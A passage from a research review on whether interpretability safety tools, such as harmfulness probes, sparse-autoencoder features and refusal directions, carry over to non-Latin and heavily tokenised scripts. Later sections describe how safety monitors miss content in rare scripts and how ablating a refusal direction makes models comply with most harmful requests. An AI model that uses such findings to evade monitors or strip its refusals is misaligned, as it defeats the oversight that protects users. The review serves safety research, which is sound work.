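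*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing heavily split scripts. It applies Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test to 14 languages, including Amharic, Gujarati, Odia and Burmese, mainly using the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Mehta and colleagues found that pieces merge progressively. When the tokenizer splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la", the model represents "Lay" at the second piece by the first layer and the full name at the third piece by the fifth. In the low-resource languages, the model never recovered at least a third of the words tested, and smaller models did worse.

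Mehta and colleagues did not analyse byte fragments separately, but their test must have included many, since this tokenizer uses about two tokens per Odia character.

They then turned the recovered words into new single tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and trained only the vectors for those tokens. The model's reading-comprehension score fell from 81.9% to 73.0% in Odia and from 76.0% to 72.8% in Burmese. For several non-Latin languages, these vectors beat simpler starting points, such as the average of the pieces' vectors, by about 20 points. The assembled vector therefore holds meaning that the separate pieces lack. The method worked poorly for languages that Qwen does not officially support, such as Amharic.

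The repetition test probably understates how well assembly works, because the model must also follow the instruction and spell the word correctly. Mehta and colleagues examined 40 Gujarati words in a smaller Qwen model and found that reasoning text had interrupted the repetition for about half.

Some byte fragments may also be harder to join because the model had little chance to learn what to do with them. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) searched model vocabularies for tokens that rarely or never occurred in training, and many were partial characters left over from the merging process. The common fragments of a script shouldn't have this problem. The pair E1 88 begins all three letters of ሰላም, so a model trained on a reasonable amount of Amharic would have seen it very often if its tokenizer merged those bytes.

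### A shared space, and whether it is English

For a tool built in English to work in another language, the model must also represent the same meaning in a similar way in both. Qian and Scherrer tested this in Gemma 3 4B, using reading-comprehension questions that the model answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. They copied the final-token vector from the successful run into the failing one. Accuracy was 22% when they copied it at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. A vector from an unrelated question never gave more than about 26%, which is roughly chance with four options.

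The answers were only option letters, so the model could have transferred just an "A" or a "B" and no richer meaning. Translation is a stricter test. Qian and Scherrer copied vectors between runs that translated the same sentence into the same target language, for example from a run translating from Hindi to a failing run translating from Kashmiri. From layer 17, this slightly improved the output, while a vector from a different sentence made it worse. The vector must therefore have contained information about the particular sentence that the model could use across source languages.

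Researchers disagree about whether this shared space is English. The best-known evidence comes from Wendler and colleagues, who in 2024 decoded the middle layers of Llama 2 by applying the model's output layer to their vectors. The output layer normally turns the last layer's vector into a prediction of the next token. English words often appeared even when the task involved no English, which suggested that the model used English as a pivot, an intermediate step between the input and output languages.

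In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) compared this kind of decoding with a method that skips the output layer. For each layer, they fitted a cluster of activations to each language, then calculated which cluster a new vector most resembled. They applied both methods to the same vectors, taken from multilingual models given exam questions in ten languages other than English. Direct decoding assigned much more of the probability to English than the cluster method did, which favoured the language of the question.

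The gap was especially clear in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, a Swiss model trained on many languages, both methods found little English. But comparing activations still showed some English in Aya-23, a multilingual model from Cohere. Its vectors moved towards the English cluster, then returned to the language of the question.

Bayazit and colleagues stress that they cannot tell which method is right, because nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly. A vector may lie among Hindi activations and still decode most easily into English. Their comparison covers models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and excludes languages with very little text online.

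Qian and Scherrer's interventions suggest that English is the default output language in the middle layers, but they don't show that the model stores content as English words. At layers 15 and 16, a vector from a run translating into English switched another run's output to English, even when the two runs were translating unrelated sentences. Content began to transfer only at layer 17, and switching the output to a specific language other than English worked only from about layer 24.

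For safety tools, having similar activations across languages matters more than whether those activations decode into English words. Using a harmfulness direction doesn't require converting the activation into words, so it could work in Hindi even if the model doesn't pass through English internally. This would require harmful and harmless Hindi prompts to differ in roughly the same direction as English ones.

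### How the model chooses a script

Many languages have more than one script, so researchers can change the writing while keeping the language and meaning fixed. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared Hindi and Arabic sentences in their own scripts with romanized versions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe could barely distinguish the two versions in the early layers but separated them almost perfectly in the late ones. The vectors for the two versions also became less similar with depth.

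To find where the model chooses its output script, the researchers copied the outputs of individual attention heads, the units that make up attention in each layer, from one version's run into the other's. Replacing the outputs of five heads in the later layers was enough to switch romanized Hindi output to Devanagari. All 70 test prompts switched when the researchers did this at every generated token, and 36% switched when they did it only at the first. Replacing the outputs of just the top three heads changed nothing.

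Many parts of the model each contribute a little to producing Latin script. Replacing the same five heads in the opposite direction switched 77% of the prompts, but no single head had a large effect. When Gurgurov and colleagues shut off the top ten heads, a fifth of the Devanagari prompts produced Latin output, while no Latin prompt switched to Devanagari. They conclude that Latin is the model's default script.

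The heads that the researchers identified on Hindi or Arabic also controlled the script in most of their tests on Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese, although switching to Latin was less reliable. All of these languages have established romanizations and plenty of training text, so the result may not extend to Ge'ez or Khmer.

Gurgurov and colleagues illustrated their method with Llama 2 because Llama 3 splits Devanagari into byte-level pieces, which make text decoded from the middle layers hard to read. English words remain recognisable in such output, so decoding may miss other languages partly because their words are split into fragments.

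These experiments mostly concern the script a model writes, not how well it understands the script it reads. They suggest that much script-specific information appears late in the network, after the layers where Qian and Scherrer found content that transfers between languages.

### Names in two scripts

In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a classifier trained on one script works on another. They asked Qwen2.5 7B whether two names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym, belonged to the same person. The test used 601 matching pairs with established spellings in both Latin and Devanagari, and one non-matching pair for each. With questions in Marathi, the model recognised 35.1% of the matches in Latin script and 8.5% in Devanagari. It correctly rejected more than 99% of the non-matches in both scripts.

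The researchers then trained a probe on the model's activations for the Latin pairs only and applied it to the Devanagari ones. The table gives results for 120 held-out pairs of each kind. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on matches and the accuracy on non-matches, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method, on Devanagari names | Balanced accuracy | Matches accepted | Non-matches accepted |
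|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's own answer | 0.525 | 5.8% | 0.8% |
| Qwen's own score plus a constant | 0.879 | 80.8% | 5.0% |
| Latin-trained probe at the question mark | 0.925 | 86.7% | 1.7% |
| Latin-trained probe at the second name | 0.933 | 88.3% | 1.7% |
| Comparison of spelling alone | 0.933 | 88.3% | 1.7% |

The model almost always answered "no", yet a probe trained without Devanagari activations sorted the same pairs well. Most of the problem was that the model's threshold for answering "yes" was too high. Adding one constant to its score for "yes" recovered 87% of the gap between its own answers and the better probe. Malayalam, which has a different script and language family, showed the same pattern. The model recognised only 5.3% of the matches, but its scores ranked matches above non-matches with an AUROC of 0.925.

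The last row of the table calls for caution because a simple comparison of spelling did as well as the probe. Two names for the same person often look alike, so Gopal and colleagues chose new non-matches with more similar names. The probe at the question mark then scored 0.908 and the spelling comparison 0.796, so the probe had detected something these measures of spelling missed. But the researchers could match the similarity closely for only 25 of the 120 test pairs, and familiarity with the names may still explain part of the result.

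The middle layers mattered most. Gopal and colleagues took pairs that the model got wrong in Devanagari and right with Latin names, and replaced the Devanagari activations in layers 12 to 17 with those from the Latin version. This corrected 50% to 71% of the errors, depending on the language of the question, though each group had only 12 to 24 cases. The effect had mostly disappeared by layers 18 to 20.

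Automatic romanization cut the average name from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 but did not reliably improve the answers, whereas the usual Latin spelling restored the Latin-script results. The automatic version matched the usual spelling for fewer than 5% of names, so the familiarity of the spelling seems to matter. The study provides weaker evidence about byte fragments, because Qwen2.5 splits Devanagari into roughly one token per character.

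### Predictions for safety tools

None of these studies tested a harmfulness probe or a refusal direction, so their implications for safety tools are predictions. A tool that reads the middle layers at or after the end of a word could work on heavily split text, because by then the model has had time to join the pieces and represent their meaning in a form that other languages share. In Gemma 3 4B, this would mean reading at around layer 17 of 34.

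The same tool should fail in the first few layers, where the last byte of an Amharic word has not yet received enough information from the earlier bytes. It should also fail on unfinished words in any layer, because a position cannot receive information from later bytes. How much this matters depends on which position a probe reads. The problem also affects dictionary features, some of which respond to a particular script.

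Even a well-placed tool may need a new threshold, like the hypothetical monitor whose Telugu scores were all 2.5 too low. A uniform shift of this kind would arise if writing a prompt in Telugu added roughly the same vector o to its activation, whatever the prompt asked. The score along a harmfulness direction v would then be

(h + o)·v = h·v + o·v.

The extra term does not depend on the request, so a constant could correct it, just as a constant corrected most of the errors in the name-matching study.

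Reading the middle layers cannot help with a word the model never assembles, such as the name of a poison it does not recognise in Odia. Busigin and Pinter's work suggests a way to detect such cases. In English, a probe on an early layer predicted whether the model would assemble a split word, with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in sentences. A similar probe for Odia could warn that a low harmfulness score is unreliable, but building one would require a different measure of success, because most Odia words have no single token for reference.

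## Dictionary features across scripts

Researchers rarely inspect the thousands of features in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) one at a time. They search the feature labels for a word such as "violence", pick a match and treat its activation as a sign of the concept. This works in another language only if the feature responds to the same meaning there, which the label doesn't show.

Serbian is unusually well suited to testing the effect of script alone, because it can be written in either Latin or Cyrillic letters and a fixed table converts one into the other without loss. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change a sentence's script while keeping its language, wording and meaning the same.

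### The same sentence in two scripts

Karne took 300 English sentences from news, travel guides and educational texts, along with professional translations into Serbian and Russian. Karne paired each sentence with a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected, and with an unrelated sentence of similar length. Karne then ran them all through Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, and recorded which Gemma Scope 2 features were active at the final token. Each layer's dictionary had 16,384 features, of which about 20 were active at a time.

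The overlap between two texts is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. If each text activates 20 features and they share 10, the overlap is 10 ÷ 30 = 0.33.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin | 0.73 |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
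| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

Changing only the script of a sentence preserved about 17 of every 20 features, so it changed fewer features than paraphrasing within English. An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which had only their meaning in common, still shared about 11 features out of 20, compared with four or five for unrelated sentences. This overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declined. That fits the experiments in which copied activations began to transfer content around the middle of the network.

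Karne found a similar pattern in two smaller Gemma 3 models and, using the Llama Scope SAEs, in Llama 3.1 8B. Overlap was lower in Llama, at 0.48 when the script changed.

### Labels that miss Serbian

Even when two sets of features overlap heavily, a particular feature may not fire. Karne therefore tested individual features using labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features that had labels for four of the model's layers. For each sentence, Karne kept the features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase and whose labels described a topic rather than a script, language or format. A feature "missed" another version of the sentence if it did not fire on that version.

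| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian in Cyrillic script | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |

At layer 16, writing Serbian in Cyrillic rather than Latin script made no measurable difference to the features' miss rate. By layer 53, the features missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48), while their miss rate on English paraphrases had halved. One feature labelled "political leaders" fired on a sentence about a leader called Hu in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Some features did the opposite, including one labelled "diseases and conditions" that missed only the Latin-script version of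 a sentence about infectious diseases.

Most of the gap between English and Serbian Cyrillic came from the language rather than the script. At layer 53, going from the English paraphrase to Latin-script Serbian added 18.3 percentage points to the gap, and switching to Cyrillic added another 9.0. Part of the 18.3 comes from how Karne chose the features, which had to fire on the English original. This gave the English paraphrase an advantage, because no Serbian text was used in the choice. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem.

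The features still carried plenty of information in Cyrillic. At layer 53 they fired on about 65% of the matching Cyrillic sentences and only 4% of unrelated ones. When Karne examined 60 misses by hand, the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences, so not every miss was a failure to detect the concept. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Cyrillic one. The label described the feature poorly even in English, and judged by that label, the feature was right not to fire on the Cyrillic version. Karne also leaves open the possibility that a more general feature fires in place of a missing one.

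Features can miss much more in smaller models. At the deepest layer tested in Gemma 3 1B, they missed 49% of the Latin-script Serbian versions and 58% of the Cyrillic ones. The figures for the 12B model were 28% and 37%, close to those for the 27B.

Karne suspects that the misses depend on how much of each kind of text the model saw in training. Russian makes up 6% to 7% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. Serbian makes up less than 0.3%, and probably more of that is in Latin script than in Cyrillic. Differences in token count explained almost none of the variation in overlap between the two Serbian scripts.

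But Serbian Cyrillic is only mildly split. Gemma's tokenizer produces 2.3 tokens per word in Cyrillic and 2.0 in Latin script, far too few for either to be split byte by byte. Also, most of the sentences were about subjects such as tourism, science and history. A feature for weapons in Amharic could behave quite differently from a feature for tourism in Serbian.

### Features tied to one script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict Karne in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*. They compared text in its native script with automatic romanizations, using four Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. For each version, they identified the neurons and SAE features most closely associated with the language. The overlap between the native and romanized sets was mostly below 0.3, and the romanized sets had almost nothing in common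 with the English ones. Even removing the accents from romanized Hindi produced a largely different set.

The results differ mainly because the two studies selected different features. Verma and colleagues measured how often each feature fired in each language, rescaled those rates so that they added up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the feature's rescaled rate in language k. With four languages, a feature for disease that fires equally often in all of them has an entropy of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A feature with a rescaled rate of 0.97 in Hindi and 0.01 in each of the others has an entropy of about 0.17. The method keeps low-entropy features, so it selects the Hindi feature and discards the disease feature. Karne did roughly the reverse by requiring each feature to fire in both English and Russian. Romanizing a Hindi sentence can therefore replace most of the features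 that mark the text as Hindi while leaving many of those that respond to its subject.

Verma and colleagues also shuffled the words in each sentence, and languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Chinese, often kept an overlap above 0.7. Features that persist through shuffling but not romanization must depend heavily on the characters or tokens themselves.

Very few features may be this specific to a language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) applied a stricter version of the same measure to Llama 3.2 1B across 15 languages. Only 540 of about two million features qualified as specific to one language, and most of those were in the middle and late layers. Features shared by at least nine of the languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

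The texts also differed in how familiar they were to the models. Serbs use both of their scripts, so Gemma has probably seen plenty of text in each. Automatic romanization of Hindi or Chinese often produces spellings that people seldom write, and Karne chose Serbian partly to avoid this problem. But familiarity cannot be the whole explanation, because Verma and colleagues found the same separation in larger models that understood romanized text better.

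A safety feature chosen from English examples alone might respond to threats in any language, or only to the English words people use to make them. Running the same threats through the model in a second script would help show which.

### What the dictionaries learned from

What an SAE can represent depends partly on the text that its developers used to train it. The main public collections differ considerably:

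| SAE collection | Language models | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Mainly English |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Same distribution as Gemma 3's own training text |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, a mostly English collection |
| EleutherAI's SAEs | Llama 3.2 1B | RedPajama-v2, a multilingual web collection |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen 3 and 3.5 | Qwen's in-house pretraining data |

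The descriptions of Gemma Scope and EleutherAI's SAEs come from Andrylie and colleagues. Calling RedPajama-v2 "multilingual" can be misleading, since it covers only English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, all in Latin script. The entry for Qwen comes from *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026). The exact mix of languages in the Qwen data is not public.

A rare script can end up without features of its own because SAE training minimises the average loss over all tokens. Suppose a new feature would reduce the reconstruction error by g whenever it was active, at a sparsity cost of λ. If it were useful on a fraction f of the tokens, adding it would lower the average loss by

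f × (g − λ).

If the training text is almost all English and only 0.01% Khmer, a feature that helps with 1 in 1,000 English tokens lowers the loss about 10,000 times as much as one that helps equally with 1 in 1,000 Khmer tokens. With only 16,384 places in the dictionary, the Khmer feature is unlikely to get one. Scripts compete for places in a tokenizer's vocabulary in much the same way.

*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) similarly argues that training SAEs on English alone leaves the features of rarer languages weak or missing. But an SAE without Khmer features could still detect a dangerous request in Khmer. If the model represents "poison" in roughly the same direction in both languages, the feature learned from English will fire on the Khmer word too. The SAE misses whatever is specific to Khmer, which stays in the reconstruction error h − ĥ.

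Qian and Scherrer measured how well three of the collections reconstruct activations from multilingual prompts, using

fidelity = 1 − ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖.

A fidelity of 0.5 means that the error is half as long as the activation. Depending on the layer, fidelity was 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma Scope 2, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen-Scope and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama Scope. Qian and Scherrer did not run one of their main feature experiments on Llama because Llama Scope's fidelity was too low. Training text may explain these differences, but so may the models, the training methods and the number of features active at once, which was higher for Gemma Scope 2 than Qwen-Scope's 50 or 100.

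These averages are for each collection, not each language, so a failure in a rare script can leave them almost unchanged. If fidelity were 0.40 on 2% of prompts and 0.95 on the rest, the average would still be 0.94. Qian and Scherrer also measured at the final token, which was a fixed part of the prompt template. Fidelity could be lower at a byte fragment in the middle of a Khmer word.

In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) studied safety features in eight languages, using SAEs they trained for Llama and Qwen. They checked the quality of those SAEs on English Wikipedia articles and held-out samples of the training mix, so these checks don't measure quality separately for Arabic or Hindi.

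Even an accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a few features capture a particular signal. Qian and Scherrer tried to switch Gemma 3 4B's output to English by adjusting three to seven features per layer, after checking by hand that each was related to the right language. Adjusting these features produced English in 0% to 5% of outputs, compared with 76% to 97% when they copied complete activations. A safety signal could likewise be spread over too many features for any one to be a reliable monitor.

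### When activation falls below the cutoff

A dictionary may contain the right feature but assign it too low a value in a rare script. Suppose a feature in Gemma Scope 2 has a threshold of 300 and an English sentence gives it a value of 350. If a translation gives a value 20% lower, 280, the SAE outputs zero for that feature, as it would if the concept were absent.

*Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that activations for medium- and low-resource languages were 26% lower than for high-resource languages at layer 6, where the gap was largest, and still 20% lower at layer 25.

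In Karne's measurements at layer 31, half of the active features were at least 67% above their thresholds, and 11.6% were within 10% of them. A uniform 20% drop would switch off every feature less than 25% above its threshold, which is more than 11.6% of the active features but fewer than half. The actual miss rates for Serbian at that layer, 20% and 23%, lie in this range. The comparison is rough, because the range is wide and the 20% drop comes from different languages and a different experiment.

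Qwen-Scope keeps the 50 or 100 strongest features at each token rather than applying a fixed threshold, so a feature can drop out without weakening if others grow stronger. If unfamiliar characters strongly activate features for script or spelling, those features could displace the ones for content.

In *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether strengthening the features Gemma 2 9B uses for correct reasoning in English would help it in other languages, though with mathematics rather than safety. Accuracy on school-level problems in Thai rose from 78.4% to 82.4%. The evidence that these particular features mattered is mixed. On a harder test, strengthening random features instead lowered the score in Korean, but in Vietnamese it raised the score slightly more than the chosen features did.

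### Features for harm and toxicity

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of whether a feature labelled "refusal", "deception" or "violence" still fires when the same text is written in a non-Latin script. The closest studies choose features by comparing activations on harmful and harmless examples, rather than by their labels.

In the most relevant study, the Qwen team looked for features of toxic text in 13 languages, including Amharic, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. For each language, they compared 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and selected up to ten features that fired much more often on the toxic ones. They then classified 1,000 new texts, flagging a text if any selected feature fired on any token. The F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic texts flagged and has a maximum of 1, was above 0.90 in English. Half of the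 test texts were toxic, so flagging every text would score 0.67.

The team then applied the English features unchanged to the other languages. They worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. The features transferred better in Qwen3 8B than in the 1.7B model.

The Russian result shows that features found in English can also work in a non-Latin script. Amharic is the closest to a direct test of heavy splitting, because Qwen's tokenizer breaks much of it into byte fragments. However, Amharic also has little training text. The toxicity dataset drew on separate collections for different languages, so some of the differences may reflect what annotators counted as toxic.

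The classification rule could work less well on heavily split text because a single active feature at any position is enough to flag a text, so more tokens create more chances for a false alarm. Toxicity also differs from the harm that most safety monitors are meant to detect, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, which can be polite.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) finds that classifiers using SAE features usually identify toxicity in several languages about as well as classifiers using a model's raw activations, and often better. Restricting the classifier to 10 to 50 features sometimes improves it slightly.

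Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked instead for features that predict whether a model will give a harmful answer. They translated questions about misusing technology into seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Chinese, and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. For each language and layer, they selected the five features most strongly associated with harmful answers and the five most strongly associated with harmless ones.

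In the late layers of all three models, the overlap between the English features and those for any other language was at most 0.125. For scale, two sets of five features that share only one have an overlap of 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11. The overlap between the Arabic and Russian features for harmful answers reached 0.515 in Qwen.

This looks much worse for English-built tools than the toxicity results do, but the two studies measured different things. Whether a feature predicts a harmful answer depends on when the model refuses, which varies between languages even if the model recognises the harm equally well in each. Upadhyaya and Sikdar acknowledge that five features are a small sample of a dictionary with tens of thousands. Several similar features could easily replace one another among the five.

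The training text may also have made English look more isolated. The SAEs for all three models were trained mainly on English, so they may have many narrow features for English text and only broad ones for everything else. The selected features would then differ between English and other languages even if the underlying activations were similar.

Features found in Hindi did affect the answers in Hindi. When Upadhyaya and Sikdar switched off the five features for harmful answers, the share of harmful answers fell from 27.2% to 8.2% in Llama, from 50.9% to 19.6% in Qwen and from 10.9% to 7.5% in Gemma. But the language models that judged the answers were told to count incoherent ones as harmless. After the change, more than a fifth of the answers from Llama and Qwen were not fully fluent, and many contained text in another language. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from damage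 to the models' Hindi. Gemma stayed fluent, but its improvement was much smaller.

In all three models, the features that best predicted harmful or harmless answers were mostly in the late layers, but in Llama and Gemma, the languages shared the most features in the middle layers. Karne's features also missed Serbian more often in deeper layers. A developer who picks the layer with the best results in English could therefore pick one where the feature transfers poorly to other languages.

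### Repairs

The easiest fix is to write better labels. Karne suggests drawing the example texts from several languages, or marking features that respond inconsistently to translations of the same sentence, but has not tested either idea. A labelling system would have to choose the strongest examples separately for each language, because a single ranking would favour languages that produce higher activations. It could then add a miss rate for each script to the label. This would warn users where a feature is unreliable, but wouldn't make the feature activate on the text it misses.

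Developers can also choose features using examples in the language they want to monitor. The Qwen team kept about 99% of its average performance across the 13 languages with a tenth of the toxic examples, or about 200 per language. Developers could realistically collect that number for many languages with little text online.

Using several features together should reduce misses. If five features each missed 34.6% of Serbian Cyrillic sentences independently, all five would miss 0.346⁵ ≈ 0.5% of them. Real features probably fail on many of the same sentences, so the benefit would be smaller. Every added feature can also cause false alarms. The Qwen team found that combining features from several layers helped most in languages where no single layer worked well.

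Another option is to lower the threshold for a particular script. The encoder calculates a value for every feature before it applies the threshold, so a monitor could read that value directly and use a lower threshold for Amharic than for English. Its developers would need labelled Amharic examples to set the lower threshold, as they would for a probe.

Training new SAEs on multilingual text is a more thorough repair. *Multilingual Steering by Design* argues that training an SAE on many languages helps it keep both the features they share and those that distinguish them. But Karne's features missed Serbian even though they came from Gemma Scope 2, whose training text had the same distribution as Gemma 3's. A script that is rare in the model's training text is just as rare in SAE training text with the same distribution, so developers would probably have to add extra Amharic or Khmer.

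A larger dictionary alone may not be enough. When Karne repeated the overlap comparison with 262,000 features per layer instead of 16,384, the pattern stayed the same and overlap fell slightly throughout. An SAE also cannot recover a distinction the model never learned, so in some cases developers would have to train the model itself on more text in the language.

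## Refusal directions across languages

Researchers usually test a dictionary feature in another language by checking whether it fires. They can test a refusal direction more strongly by removing it from the model's activations and counting how many harmful requests the model still refuses. If removing a direction computed from English prompts also stops refusals in Thai, refusal in the two languages must depend on something they share.

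### The universality claim

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues ran this test in 14 languages. They concluded that the refusal direction is nearly the same in all "safety-aligned" languages, those in which the model reliably refuses harmful requests.

The PolyRefuse dataset combines harmful instructions from three English safety datasets with ordinary instructions from a fourth dataset. It also includes Google Translate versions of these prompts in 13 other languages. Because every language has the same prompts, differences between two languages' refusal directions shouldn't come from subject matter.

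For each language, the researchers calculated candidate directions as the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and at each of the fixed template tokens that follow the prompt. They rejected candidates whose removal changed the model's predictions too much, then chose the one whose removal most reduced refusals on a separate set of prompts.

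They also filtered the harmful prompts. If P is the probability that the model's answer opens with a typical refusal word, the refusal score is

ln(P / (1 − P)),

which is negative when P is below one half. Wang and colleagues discarded harmful prompts with negative scores, so each direction compares harmless prompts with harmful ones that the model would probably refuse. In a language where the model refuses almost nothing, few prompts pass this filter.

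They then tested each model on 572 new harmful prompts per language. They translated the answers back into English and used a classifier called WildGuard to judge whether the model had complied. The table shows compliance before any intervention for the six languages with non-Latin scripts, along with English and Yoruba, a West African language written in Latin letters.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
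|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Russian | 3.8% | 9.6% | 2.6% |
| Arabic | 6.1% | 16.3% | 3.8% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in all the safety-aligned languages, including the six with non-Latin scripts. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well as the English one. Removing any of the three brought compliance in those languages close to or above 90% in all three models. In Yoruba, Gemma already complied with 57% of the requests, and removing the English direction raised that to 87%.

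The intervention could have caused such large changes by damaging the models, so Wang and colleagues tested Llama's general abilities. Removing the English direction cut its refusal rate from 99% to 2%, while its score on a broad knowledge exam fell only from 68.5% to 68.0%. Removing a candidate direction from layer 3 instead cut the refusal rate to 55%, but the model's score on science questions fell from 52.4% to 32.8%. A drop in refusals is therefore weak evidence of a refusal direction unless the model keeps its other abilities. Wang and colleagues ran this check only for the English direction in Llama.

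A model can also comply with a harmful request without writing anything harmful. In one Korean example, Gemma no longer refused to write a campaign shaming overweight people, but the campaign it wrote encouraged people to feel good about their bodies. Wang and colleagues counted this as compliance, though they found such answers fairly rare.

Adding the English refusal direction instead lowered Gemma's compliance to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

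### Why the directions transfer

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by showing that the directions are roughly parallel. The cosine similarity between languages was highest in the middle layers, around layer 12 in Llama and layers 19 to 23 in Gemma. Suppose the cosine between the English and Thai directions is c, and a Thai prompt has a signal of strength s along the Thai direction. Removing the English direction leaves

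s × (1 − c²)

of that signal. With c = 0.9, only 19% remains, but with c = 0.5, 75% does. Two directions can therefore differ somewhat and still be nearly interchangeable in a removal test.

The similarity of the directions makes it less obvious why models comply more often in some languages than in others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts, which they measured with the silhouette score. A prompt's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from the other prompts in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. The score approaches 1 for tight, distant groups and 0 for overlapping ones.

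In Llama, the average was 0.50 for English but 0.22 for German, 0.23 for Chinese and 0.24 for Thai. Yoruba scored 0.32, higher than German, even though Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Poor separation by this measure therefore cannot explain the Yoruba failures. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba prompts formed compact groups that were still poorly separated.

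Another of their measurements suggests that many of the failures to refuse depend on where a prompt's activations lie along a direction. They calculated the mean difference in activations between harmful prompts that a model answered and those it refused. When they subtracted this difference from the activations of the answered prompts, the models refused at least 75% of those prompts in each of the six languages tested, which included Japanese, Korean, Russian, Thai and Chinese.

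### Languages in which the model rarely refuses

Directions taken from Yoruba transferred poorly to other languages. But Yoruba was the only language in PolyRefuse in which the models usually complied with harmful requests, so the result could have been peculiar to Yoruba. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik added. Before any intervention, the model complied with 4.9% of the harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

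These baselines make the results hard to compare. Removing a refusal direction can raise compliance by up to 95 percentage points in English but only 8 in Tajik, because the model already complies with nearly everything. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the largest increase possible:

normalised effect = (after − before) / (1 − before).

Removing the English refusal direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 0.879 to 0.977. Compliance could have risen by at most 0.121, so the normalised effect is 0.098 / 0.121 = 0.81, meaning that the intervention eliminated 81% of refusals.

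The table shows compliance after removing each direction, with the normalised effect in brackets.

| Source of the direction | Tested on English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 99.8% (1.00) | 99.8% (1.00) | 97.7% (0.81) | 99.1% (0.89) |
| Belarusian | 93.2% (0.93) | 95.5% (0.94) | 89.5% (0.13) | 96.5% (0.56) |
| Bashkir | 5.9% (0.01) | 43.9% (0.25) | 72.2% (−1.30) | 84.6% (−0.91) |
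| Tajik | 33.2% (0.30) | 71.9% (0.63) | 88.6% (0.06) | 92.0% (0.00) |

The English direction worked in every language, and the Belarusian one worked in all but Bashkir. Directions from Bashkir and Tajik had no consistent effect, even in the languages they came from. Ivanova concludes that a language provides a usable direction only if the model often refuses in that language.

The conclusion is a little too strong for Tajik, whose direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 25% to 72%. The direction could partly capture refusal, or the increase could reflect general damage to the model, as with the layer-3 candidate in Llama.

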